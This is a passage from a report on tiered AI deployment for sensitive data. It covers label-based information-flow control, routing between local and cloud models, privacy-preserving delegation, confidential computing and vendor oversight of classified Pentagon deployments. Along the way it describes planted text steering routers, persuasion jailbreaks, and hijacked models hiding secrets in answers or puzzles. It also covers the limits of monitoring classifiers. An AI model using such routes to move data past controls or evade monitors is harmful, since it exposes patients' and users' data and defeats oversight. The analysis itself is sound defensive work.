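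Marks do little good if the model has to enforce them. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of whether AI agents reveal private information, included 44 cases in which an explicit confidentiality warning surrounded the sensitive text. When testers probed the ten agents, only three leaked less in these cases than in the others. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the warnings did not necessarily make the other agents worse, but the result is a good reason to have separate software remove secret paragraphs before the model sees them.

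### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries that label through every step of an agent's work. Before the agent sends an email or changes a file, separate software compares the label with the destination and blocks the action if the rules forbid it. A model that falls for a planted instruction can't override the block, just as it can't override the rule against writing down.

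Strict enforcement can also stop much legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on simulated office tasks, then tried FIDES, a system that keeps restricted text out of the main model's context. That model gets only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the text, a second model with no tools reads the text and answers.

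| Tasks completed without an attack | No label checks | Label checks, basic agent | Label checks, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack in the test. FIDES recovered some of the lost work in three of the four areas, but did worse on travel, where most tasks complied with the rules anyway and GPT-4o handled the placeholders poorly. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 percent. The tests mainly restricted untrusted data, so they provide less evidence about how much work is lost when protecting secrets.

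Flowsh, from November 2026, is more relevant to tiers because most of its test tasks involved confidential data. It stores each label with the file, so a saved summary keeps its label in later sessions. *Kairos* (2026), a similar system, also requires this, so that an agent can't remove a label by saving data and reading it back. Storing labels prevents this kind of leak, but it also preserves over-labelling.

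Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. Without restrictions or approvals, the agent completed 94.1 percent. When Flowsh blocked every doubtful action, the agent completed 58.8 percent overall and 22.2 percent of tasks that mixed confidential and untrusted data. When a simulated approver could permit blocked actions, overall completion rose to 88.2 percent, with about one approval request per completed task. The simulated approver never made a mistake, but real people are less careful. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 percent of permission requests in its coding tool.

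A secret network would probably need more approvals than these tests did, because it could not allow one exception that Flowsh made. Flowsh let the agent send confidential data anywhere as long as everything the agent had read came from trusted sources, on the theory that the user must have intended it. The researchers acknowledge that removing this exception may require more approvals.

Flowsh also raises labels needlessly. If a command opens a confidential file without reading it, everything the command writes is labelled confidential. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much each passage affects the model's output, so that software could ignore the labels of passages with almost no effect. That could greatly reduce over-labelling, but a secret can be a single word, so a passage with a small effect could still leak one.

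Another approach is to let a temporary copy of the agent read the restricted data. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the copy can return only an answer from a fixed list, and the main agent's label does not rise. The system completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks in the researchers' tests, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

A hijacked copy could still choose a false answer from the list. Together, 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so an office should also limit the number of questions.

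Dividing work among several agents helps too, because each one's label rises separately. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents and found that labels spread less when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, which follows from the high-water mark rule, since labels can only rise without some way to lower them. The simulation used no real language model, so its results can't be used to predict how many tasks would fail.

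### Expiry dates and human review

An expiry date lowers a label without anyone rereading the document. Under the US regulations on eCFR, the government's online rulebook, an official classifying information first looks for an expiry date or event less than 10 years away. If none fits, the period is usually 10 years and generally no more than 25. If an older document has no date, the regulations allow an authorised official to declassify it or set a new date.

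Errors in dates spread as well. Under the executive order, a document based on several sources stays secret for the longest period set by any of them, so one source with a 25-year period can keep a whole summary secret for that long. In its 2022 audit, the DoD Inspector General found that 16 of 43 guides did not specify how long information should stay secret.

Ten years is far too long for an AI assistant whose store fills up in weeks. The office could more simply delete most answers and keep only those that someone chooses to save and label. German reports that secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session, which stops summaries from returning to the store.

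A person can also downgrade a summary after reading it, which is the most direct repair but takes time. If an office writes 200 summaries a day from harmless documents and 64 percent of the summaries become Secret, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of those needs almost 11 hours a day. Correcting the source document's label is much more efficient. If the office records which documents went into each summary, software can find every summary that used the road-repair schedule and recalculate its label. A reviewer then needs to check only the summaries whose labels would fall, in case someone has added a secret or the combined facts reveal one.

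### Recovering from a spill

A spill occurs when data reaches a tier that isn't approved for it. The office first has to block access to the document and remove it from the search index, so that it doesn't spread further. It can then use the same record of sources to find summaries that may repeat the secret, and check logs, backups and saved conversations for other copies. If it deleted only the original, the assistant could still retrieve the secret from those summaries or copies.

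If the data went to a vendor, the office can ask the vendor to delete it but may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone. Recovery is even harder once a model has been trained on the data. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested the open-weight model Pythia-6.9B on 500 of its training documents containing a real identifier, such as an email address. Given the opening of each document and many attempts, the model reproduced the exact identifier for 83 of them, or 16.6 percent. It did not when given the opening of a different document, which suggests that it had memorised those texts.

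Deleting a training file does not remove what the model has learned from it. The office may have to withdraw the model and go back to a version trained before the spill, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Sometimes the only remedy is to make the secret useless. The office can change a leaked password in minutes, but it may have to move an informant to safety if the report named one.

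## Routing requests and splitting tasks between tiers

Once a request has a label, software called a router can use the label to decide which model receives the request. Some systems also split the request, so that a weak local model handles the private details and a strong cloud model does the harder reasoning.

Suppose a clinic has a measles outbreak. Forty patients need an appointment in a separate room this week, but only 25 are left. A receptionist asks the AI assistant to draw up a schedule and attaches a list of their names, diagnoses, urgency ratings and free times. The clinic could handle her request in four ways.

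| Design | What the cloud vendor receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole request to one tier | Nothing, if the list stays local | The local model may produce a poor schedule |
| Remove or disguise the sensitive parts | The request, with codes instead of names | The vendor can still tell that there is an outbreak |
| Consult the cloud without revealing the task | A puzzle on another subject with the same mathematics | Many requests cannot be turned into puzzles |
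| Bring the capable model to the data | The whole request, on protected hardware or in a restricted region | The clinic has to trust the protection |

### Sending the whole request to one tier

The simplest router sends a clinic's patient list to the clinic's own server because the list contains diagnoses. No patient data leaves the building, but the weaker local model may book two people into the same slot when it schedules appointments.

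The router should first use the data's label to rule out any tier that isn't allowed to receive it, and then pick the best model from the remaining tiers. It also has to consider the whole conversation, because a chat model normally receives the earlier messages along with the new one. If a user shares a patient list and later writes "Move the second one to Friday", the model handling that request would normally receive the list too.

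Many routers on the market choose between a strong model and a cheap one to save money, and ignore sensitivity. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three open-source routers and two commercial ones from Amazon in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*. The routers often chose a model based more on a request's subject than on its difficulty, and most of them sent harmful requests to the weaker model.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
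|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open source) | 4% |
| BERT (open source) | 8% |
| Causal language model (open source) | 48% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 10% |
| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 69% |

This matters because the weaker model may be easier to jailbreak (talk into breaking its safety rules). In the main experiment, every attack on the weaker model, Mistral-7B, succeeded. GPT-4o refused the plain harmful requests and one type of attack, but 60 percent of the attacks that used persuasion succeeded. The models are old, and the test used only 50 harmful requests, each in three versions. Still, the problem could be worse in a tiered office. If its isolated model has weaker safeguards, a router of this kind would send the most suspicious requests to the tier with the most sensitive files.

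Kassem and colleagues also found that adding words about mathematics or coding to a request on another subject switched it to the stronger model about 98 percent of the time. If a router judges sensitivity from the text in a similar way, a planted sentence might make it send a patient list to the cloud. A label attached to the file is harder to manipulate.

The study found no privacy concern in how the routers handled personal data, because they split it fairly evenly between the two models. But if a clinic had approved only one of the models for patient data, an even split would send roughly half of that data to the unapproved model.

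### What the router and its logs reveal

An outside company that runs the router can read every request, including those it sends to the clinic's own server. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the model by secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the input. A simple version is very slow, and much of the paper is about speeding it up. A clinic with its own server can run the router there instead, so that no outside company sees every request.

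The router's choices can also reveal what people are asking about. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveys eleven routing systems and cloud platforms and finds that at least six can record who made each request and which model handled it, even when the customer has turned off content logging. When Chen ran routers on 1.7 million real chat requests, RouteLLM sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length.

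Small differences like this add up over many requests. Using 20 of RouteLLM's decisions per user, Chen's method was right 71 percent of the time when telling users who often asked medical questions from users who never did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a router that sorts requests by subject, it was right 92 percent of the time. Chen treats both results as exploratory because the labels for medical questions were unreliable, and calls the 92 percent figure an upper estimate.

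A tiered office makes this much easier, because its router is meant to separate sensitive requests from the rest. Anyone who can read the log, perhaps someone in finance checking the bill, can see when a manager suddenly starts using the isolated tier. *AVEC* (2025) proposes reporting the choice wrongly some of the time. The privacy setting ε controls how often the record is true:

P(record is true) = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

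With ε = 1, the record is true 73 percent of the time. An observer's advantage is then at most tanh(ε/2) = 0.46, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. Only the record can be randomised, because randomising the route would send real patient lists to the cloud. False records would also make the log much less useful for investigating a leak, so most offices would do better to limit who can read the log.

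### When the local model is down

If the clinic's server crashes, the router can refuse the receptionist's request, queue it until the server is back, or send it to the cloud model instead.

Refusing the request keeps the data safe, but the receptionist has to make the schedule by hand. Queuing suits work that can wait, but the wait may be much longer than the outage. If staff send 40 requests an hour and the server is down for three hours, 120 requests pile up. If the server can handle 60 an hour when it returns, the queue shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes another six hours to clear. The queue also contains patient data, so it has to stay in the local tier.

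Silently falling back to the cloud defeats the rule that patient lists stay local. Ordinary routing software often retries a failed request with another model, which is sensible when the models differ only in price. Here, a retry would send the lists to the cloud whenever the local server failed. The receptionist would see no error and might get a better schedule than usual, so she would have no reason to report it.

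In the earlier example of an office with 2,000 sensitive prompts, the detector caught 1,900 and missed 100. If the server were unavailable for 5 percent of the prompts the detector caught, silent fallback would send out another 95 and almost double the leak. A slow server can have the same effect if the router treats a long wait as a failure. An attacker could trigger the fallback by flooding the server with requests.

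A spare server approved for the same data is a safe fallback. For emergencies, the clinic could let a named doctor approve a single request after seeing exactly what would be sent. Without that approval, the router should be unable to send a local-only request to the cloud. The clinic can test this by switching off the server and checking whether any labelled test requests reach the cloud.

### Removing or disguising the sensitive parts

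In the second design, the local model replaces each patient's name with a code and sends the result to the cloud model. The cloud model returns a schedule for patients P1 to P40, and the local model puts the names back. This works well for a schedule because the names don't affect who should go first.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of task to research as privacy-conscious delegation. The aim is to get the best possible answer from a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong one, while telling the strong one as little as possible. In the paper's system, the local model writes a new prompt without the private details, the cloud model answers it, and the local model combines that answer with the original request.

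The test used 237 real requests to ChatGPT that contained personal details. Another model judged whether each answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original. Leakage is the average share of the personal details that reached the cloud.

| Method | Answers judged as good | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON, combining Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini | 85.5% | 7.5% |
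| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the details blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |

Redacting sensitive details and sending the request to the cloud model gave worse answers than keeping everything on the small local model. PAPILLON beat the local model by only 4 points, or about nine requests out of 237, and some of that gap could be chance. The judge's ratings also matched those of human raters on only about two-thirds of the answers checked. With a gap this small, many clinics would reasonably choose the local model and leak nothing. Delegation makes more sense when the local model is much worse than the cloud model.

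Rewriting a request can also change its meaning. In one case, a user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the cloud model a question about cheap methods of transport.

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, split each request into sentences and trained a small router to send each sentence to the local or the cloud model. During training, the router earned a reward R for each request:

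R = G − λx²

G is 1 if the final answer is as good as the cloud model's and 0 if it is not, x is the share of personal details that leaked, and λ is the weight given to leaks. If revealing details turns a bad answer into a good one, the router's score rises as long as λx² is less than 1, which means x must be below 1/√λ. At the default λ of 5, the router can raise its score this way while revealing up to about 45 percent of the details.

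On PAPILLON's test, Privacy-R1 scored 86.1 percent with 4.5 percent leakage, slightly better than PAPILLON on both measures. Its lead was larger on 204 medical conversations to which GPT-5 had added invented names, dates and record numbers. Privacy-R1 scored 89.5 percent with 5.1 percent leakage, while PAPILLON scored 82.0 percent with 9.2 percent leakage. The local model alone scored 55.0 percent.

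The baselines may be unreliable, however. For the first test, Hui and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B alone scored 71.8 percent, but Li and colleagues had measured 81.5 percent. The PAPILLON system scored 71.8 percent before its developers tuned its prompts, and the baselines for the three other local models that both studies used also match PAPILLON's untuned scores. Hui and colleagues may have copied the wrong column, which would make delegation look more useful than it is.

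Changing λ shows what stronger privacy costs. These results are for the medical conversations with a different local model, Qwen2-7B.

| λ | Answers judged as good | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 79.2% | 1.2% |

An average can hide very bad cases. When the researchers trained a version with a penalty of λx instead of λx², quality was almost the same, but 16.2 percent of conversations lost more than 80 percent of their details. With the squared penalty, only 1.1 percent did (about two patients in 204). Hui and colleagues warn against using the system where no leak is acceptable, which rules it out for classified work.

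Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, let the router choose between the cloud, the local model and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, software randomly swaps sensitive details for others of the same kind before the prompt leaves. The cloud model writes an outline, and the local model completes it using the original request. If a detail has K possible values, the chance that the true one survives is:

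p = e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1)

With ten possible towns and ε = 2, the prompt sent to the vendor contains the real town 45 percent of the time, but the vendor can't be sure which prompts contain it. PRISM applies the formula to the type of detail and then to its value.

GPT-4o graded answers to 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. PRISM's answers averaged 6.88 out of 10, compared with 8.14 for the cloud model alone and 5.09 for the local model alone, so PRISM closed a little over half of the gap between the two models. The 40 general-knowledge questions were not sensitive, so sending them straight to the cloud would have raised PRISM's average without testing how well it disguises sensitive details.

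### Relying on the weaker model to find the secrets

All these systems rely on local software, often the weak model itself, to detect private information. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026) tested this step separately. Its design has four tiers, from free public services to hardware that the institution controls, and a local model cleans each prompt before it goes out.

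In a test on 1,000 invented prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 420 of 3,250 secrets, or 12.9 percent. It caught all the personal details but missed 33.6 percent of the passwords, network addresses and similar secrets in long computer logs that had been pasted in whole. On the hardest prompts, a 30-billion-parameter model missed 54.4 percent of secrets and a 70-billion-parameter model missed 1.2 percent. Langiu recommends running a pattern scanner first, because passwords and record numbers often have a fixed format that ordinary software can recognise.

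After the local model finds a private detail, it has to decide what to do with it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed or replaced statements, and measured how the answers changed. When the user wanted a specific task done, replacing a medical detail with a false one usually did more harm than removing it, because the cloud model based its answer on the false detail. When the user wanted personal support, replacing worked slightly better than removing.

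The clinic could safely invent names for the measles list, but not urgency ratings. Removing a fact may also achieve little if other details imply it, as when a prompt omits "measles" but still mentions a rash, a separate room and a list of unvaccinated contacts.

### What the leakage figures leave out

The studies define a leak differently, so a clinic cannot compare their percentages directly.

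| Study | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Share of listed personal details, such as names and employers, in the outgoing prompt | Illnesses and other private facts that are not identifiers |
| Hui and colleagues | The same share, across everything sent to the cloud | How serious each detail is |
| Zhan and colleagues | A mathematical limit on what each altered detail reveals | Details the scanner overlooks, and what the other words imply |
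| Liu and colleagues | Share of statements revealing a personal attribute that remain in the prompt | What the vendor can infer from the request as a whole |

Liu and colleagues built their own local model to clean prompts. Even in its privacy-first mode, it left 40.5 percent of the sensitive statements in place. PAPILLON leaked only slightly less when they ran it on the same 200 prompts, although its developers had reported a leak rate of 7.5 percent. The developers used different prompts, but much of the gap is probably because Liu and colleagues counted whole statements about a person's life instead of just names and similar details.

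To catch prompts that identify someone without a name, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, add an estimate of how many people fit the description, a number known as k. If a town has 50,000 people, 1 in 100 is a nurse and 1 in 50 of the nurses is pregnant, then:

k = 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 10

A prompt about a pregnant nurse in that town therefore matches about ten people, and one more fact could identify her. The estimate depends on a language model's knowledge of population statistics, which the researchers did not check against real data. In their tests, the estimate also hardly changed when direct leakage changed. With one local model, leakage rose from 35 to 67 percent, while the average anonymity score fell only from 94 to 89 out of 100. A clinic should use k as an extra warning alongside a count of details.

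None of this hides the purpose of the request. Even if the clinic replaces every name with a code, the vendor will still see that the clinic has 40 measles patients and too few appointments.

### Consulting the cloud without revealing the task

*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PriCon, a system that tries to hide the task's purpose as well. The local model turns the task into a mathematical problem and sets it in an unrelated story. The measles schedule, for example, might become a question about scheduling jobs on a shared computer. The cloud model explains how to solve the problem, and the local model applies the method to the real patients.

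The researchers' example is sharing out medical supplies among hospitals. Suppose there are three boxes of a drug for two hospitals that need two each, and a missing box does three times as much harm at hospital A as at hospital B. Giving A two boxes and B one causes a harm of 1, while giving A one and B two causes a harm of 3. PriCon can turn these choices into routes through a network, where each step represents the number of boxes given to a hospital and its length is the harm from any shortage there. The cloud model receives only a request to find the shortest route, and the local model translates that route back into numbers of boxes.

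The researchers tested the disguise on 100 tasks by asking the cloud model to guess the real setting and purpose from all the messages it had received. The table shows how often its first guess got both right, across three local models.

| Method | Setting and purpose guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Send the task as it is | 95–98% |
| Remove names and numbers | 93–96% |
| Hide the request among 20 decoys | 3–4% |
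| PriCon | 0% |

PriCon used roughly four to five times as many tokens (the small units of text that models process) as sending the task directly. The method with 20 decoys used about 20 times as many.

Every method, including the plain request, completed all the tasks, so the test was too easy to show whether the disguise makes the cloud model's answers worse. One of the three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are private, so a clinic could not run it on its own server. The guesser saw only the messages, but a real vendor also knows which customer is paying and might become suspicious if a clinic sent many questions about computer jobs.

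The method does not suit questions of fact. The clinic can disguise a schedule, but it can't ask which measles treatment is safe in pregnancy without mentioning measles, treatment or pregnancy. Wang and colleagues suggest answering such questions from a local library.

For classified work, both disguising methods are subject to the rule against moving information to a lower classification level, so someone with authority has to release each prompt, however harmless it looks. A good disguise makes that decision harder, because the reviewer has to work out whether a puzzle about network routes contains anything about a radar site. A local model taken over by a planted instruction could also hide a secret in the puzzle's numbers.

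### Bringing the capable model to the data

The fourth design sends the whole measles list to a strong model in a place that the clinic trusts. The agreements to put frontier models on IL6 and IL7 networks follow this approach, and rely on separate buildings, networks and staff. Confidential computing relies on the processor instead. It keeps data encrypted in the server's memory so that the cloud company's own administrators cannot read it:

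1. When the protected part of the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The clinic's computer sends a random number and asks for proof. The processor returns a report with the number and the fingerprint, signed with a secret key tied to the chip. This step is called attestation.
3. The clinic's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. The random number shows that the report is new.
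4. The clinic's computer sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
5. The processor decrypts the list there, runs the model and sends back an encrypted schedule.

A large model also needs graphics chips with the same protection, which some recent data-centre chips offer.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software, but not that the software is safe. If the program saves every prompt to a file, the attestation report will still correctly show that this program is running, so someone has to inspect the program first.

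Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, tries to solve the inspection problem. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers the device has checked can read it, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple. The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system that gives administrators no way to log in and inspect them. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it.

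Apple also publishes the server software and records each version in a public log that it can add to but not quietly change. The user's device refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. To spy on one user with altered software, Apple would have to list that software where outside researchers could find it. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it makes the chips, the servers' software and the device that does the checking.

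Researchers have found several ways around confidential computing in general. Some attacks exploit bugs in the protected software or the chip's own code. Others use information visible from outside, such as how long operations take. Chen cites researchers who inferred the topic of encrypted AI conversations from the size and timing of the data packets, which encrypting the server's memory does not change. An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to place a device between the processor and its memory. Researchers have extracted signing keys this way in some experiments, and an attacker with such a key could forge the report that the clinic relies on.

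A government cloud region protects against different people.

| | Confidential computing | Private Cloud Compute | Government cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Encrypted memory | Apple's chips, restricted software and a public log | Vetted staff, separate facilities and limited customers |
| Evidence for the user | A signed report from the server | A signed report checked against the log | Audits and official authorisation |
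| Who might still read the data | Someone who breaks the chip or its software | The same, or Apple if its safeguards fail | An insider at the provider, or an intruder |
| Choice of model | Any that the host can run and its owner allows | Apple's choice | Those approved for the region |

For the radar analyst, attestation can't replace official approval, because a secret report needs an IL6 environment and a signed attestation from a server in an ordinary commercial region doesn't meet that requirement. Using encrypted memory inside a secret region would also make it harder for an administrator like Snowden to read the analyst's prompts, though he could still copy the original files from wherever the network stores them.

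Confidential computing might also persuade a vendor to let a clinic run a private model on its own premises, because the encrypted memory would protect the weights from the clinic. However, the clinic would be able to open the machine, so the vendor would face the same risk that cloud customers now face from their cloud providers.

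## Overseeing each tier

Even when a request goes to the right tier, the model can make a dangerous mistake or the user can ask for something forbidden, and someone has to notice. In a commercial cloud, the vendor does much of this monitoring. An isolated tier keeps the vendor out, so the organisation has to do it itself.

### What outsiders can see and change

The table describes typical arrangements, though contracts vary. Edge devices are machines such as laptops, vehicles or drones that run a model where people use it.

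| | Public cloud | Restricted cloud | Classified cloud | Fully local or edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts and outputs | The customer, the vendor's filters and sometimes its staff | The customer and approved staff at the host; the vendor if the contract allows | Cleared users and administrators; the vendor only through cleared staff, if at all | Whoever controls the machine |
| Who can update the filters and the model | The vendor, at any time | The vendor or host, within the terms of its authorisation | The host, after government tests; some vendors also run their own filters | The local administrator |
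| Who can investigate a complaint | The vendor, with the customer | The customer and host, with the vendor's help | Cleared investigators | The organisation, if it kept a log |
| How a fault found elsewhere reaches the tier | The vendor changes the service for everyone | The vendor repeats the change in a separate region | Staff bring in a fix or a new model and test it | Someone reads a warning and installs a fix by hand |
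| Who outside learns of an incident | Often the vendor, then perhaps regulators and other customers | The host and the supervising agency | Cleared officials and inspectors | Perhaps nobody |

A vendor can only monitor text that passes through software it can reach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes two versions of Claude in its undisputed facts. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if someone in the government reads them.

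Updates differ for a similar reason. In a commercial cloud, the vendor changes one shared service. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it has supplied it for the Pentagon's systems. To correct a fault, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the department test before anyone uses it. A clinic's administrator can change the filter on a local server in minutes, but can also remove it without anyone outside noticing.

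A vendor can resolve complaints most easily when it can see what went wrong. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude, which it was using instead of Claude Gov, was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. If the prompts had been on a classified network, Anthropic could not have read them, and officials would have had to describe the fault or reproduce it with invented text.

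Some incidents never become known outside the tier. Privacy laws often require a clinic to report a data breach, but a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy doesn't count as one. If the clinic says nothing, the same model may go on making the same mistake at other clinics. Staff on a secret network may not be allowed to warn others even if they want to.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

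OpenAI has tried to keep some vendor oversight inside the classified tier in its agreement with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, lists three uses that OpenAI will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

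To enforce these limits, the company relies on four arrangements:

- The Pentagon can use the models only through a cloud, and OpenAI will not install them on edge devices.
- OpenAI runs and updates a "safety stack", the filters and other controls around the model. It includes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and forbidden.
- Engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
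- The contract contains limits on use, and OpenAI could end it if the government broke them.

Running the model in the cloud lets OpenAI see the prompts and update its classifiers, which it could not do on a drone with no outside connection. The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This is only partly reassuring, because a cloud model can still help choose targets. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system, on classified networks.

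OpenAI claims that its design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier can probably catch a blatant request, such as an order to track a named American journalist. But if an analyst asks the model to match 500 phone numbers with addresses, the text may not show whether the owners are Americans or why she wants the addresses. The classifier also can't see what she does with the answer after she copies it into another program. OpenAI could therefore detect some violations but could not prove that there were none.

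The contract's wording adds to this difficulty. The March update bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from companies. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns that the word "intentionally" might allow the model to gather information about Americans as a by-product of a wider task. A former Pentagon official speaking to The Intercept (2026) raised a similar objection.

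OpenAI also wrote that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract excluded these agencies, because that would keep the tools from urgent intelligence work. Carson is not a neutral critic, since Anthropic partly funds his political group. Only the full contract could settle whether he is right.

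OpenAI published excerpts of the contract, and Tillipman noted in March that even its legal form was unknown. The form matters because some defence deals, called other transaction agreements, fall outside the usual procurement rules. In those deals, a company can challenge the government's conduct only through whatever procedure they negotiated. OpenAI's statement also omits how many prompts its cleared staff may read, how often the classifiers are wrong, and whether the staff may report a violation to executives who lack clearances. The agreement OpenAI signed in May for IL6 and IL7 may have changed some of these terms.

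Other vendors on the same networks have accepted different terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. If one network offers both models and OpenAI's filter blocks an officer's request, the officer may be able to send it to Gemini instead, so the filter may limit only what people do with OpenAI's model.

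### The presidential rule against vendor control

The government's main worry is that a company could interfere with a system during a military operation. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful uses.

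In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. By his account, they had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to their limits. Commanders have good reason to reject that arrangement, because an executive might be slow to answer or refuse.

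But Michael's fear of sabotage did not match how the Pentagon ran Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic could not change a deployed model and could enforce its limits only through the contract.

On 5 June, President Trump signed a broader rule, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that national security staff depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to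 two of the president's advisers within 30 days. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) says a waiver could cover the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly get the newest models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the capability gap between the public and the national security workforce. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that a sole supplier might fall behind. Having several vendors also protects the Pentagon if one company withdraws.

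NSPM-11 moves much of the oversight into the government. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and orders defence and intelligence officials to write standard tests. It also holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Two former officials assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, considers it a sensible way to manage the government's dependence on technology it did not build, but notes that nobody has settled who decides what a system may lawfully do. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the previous policy than the White House admits, but doubts that everyone will trust this administration to follow the memorandum.

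The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, is more critical. The memorandum cancelled a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new text contains no such framework. EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of American citizens, because constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too. OpenAI's contract uses the broader term "U.S. persons".

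EPIC is right about the memorandum itself, but officials could replace some of the lost safeguards elsewhere. NSPM-11 ordered a policy on AI governance for national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements. It also ordered a classified annex, so the public will not be able to judge all the rules.

### Whether OpenAI can meet both sets of terms

If OpenAI can block a request or change a filter whenever it likes, it has the kind of power that NSPM-11 forbids. How serious the conflict is depends partly on whether the phrase about government knowledge and approval applies to everything in the list or only to material changes. If it applies only to material changes, a company is never allowed to have the power to prevent a use, even with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* supports the looser reading, since it describes the aim as preventing anyone from disabling, degrading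 or modifying a system without prior approval.

On the looser reading, OpenAI could keep some of its controls but not all of them.

| OpenAI's control | Effect of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Monitor use through classifiers and cleared staff | Allowed, as the rule restricts interference and not observation |
| Block requests with a filter that the government has approved | Probably allowed |
| Make a material change to a filter without asking | Forbidden |
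| Stop the service after a breach of contract | Forbidden unless the government has agreed to it |

Ending the contract may be unrealistic even where its terms allow it. Tillipman cites a report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. In ordinary federal contracts, a company that disputes the government's conduct usually has to keep working and seek money later, after the forbidden use has happened.

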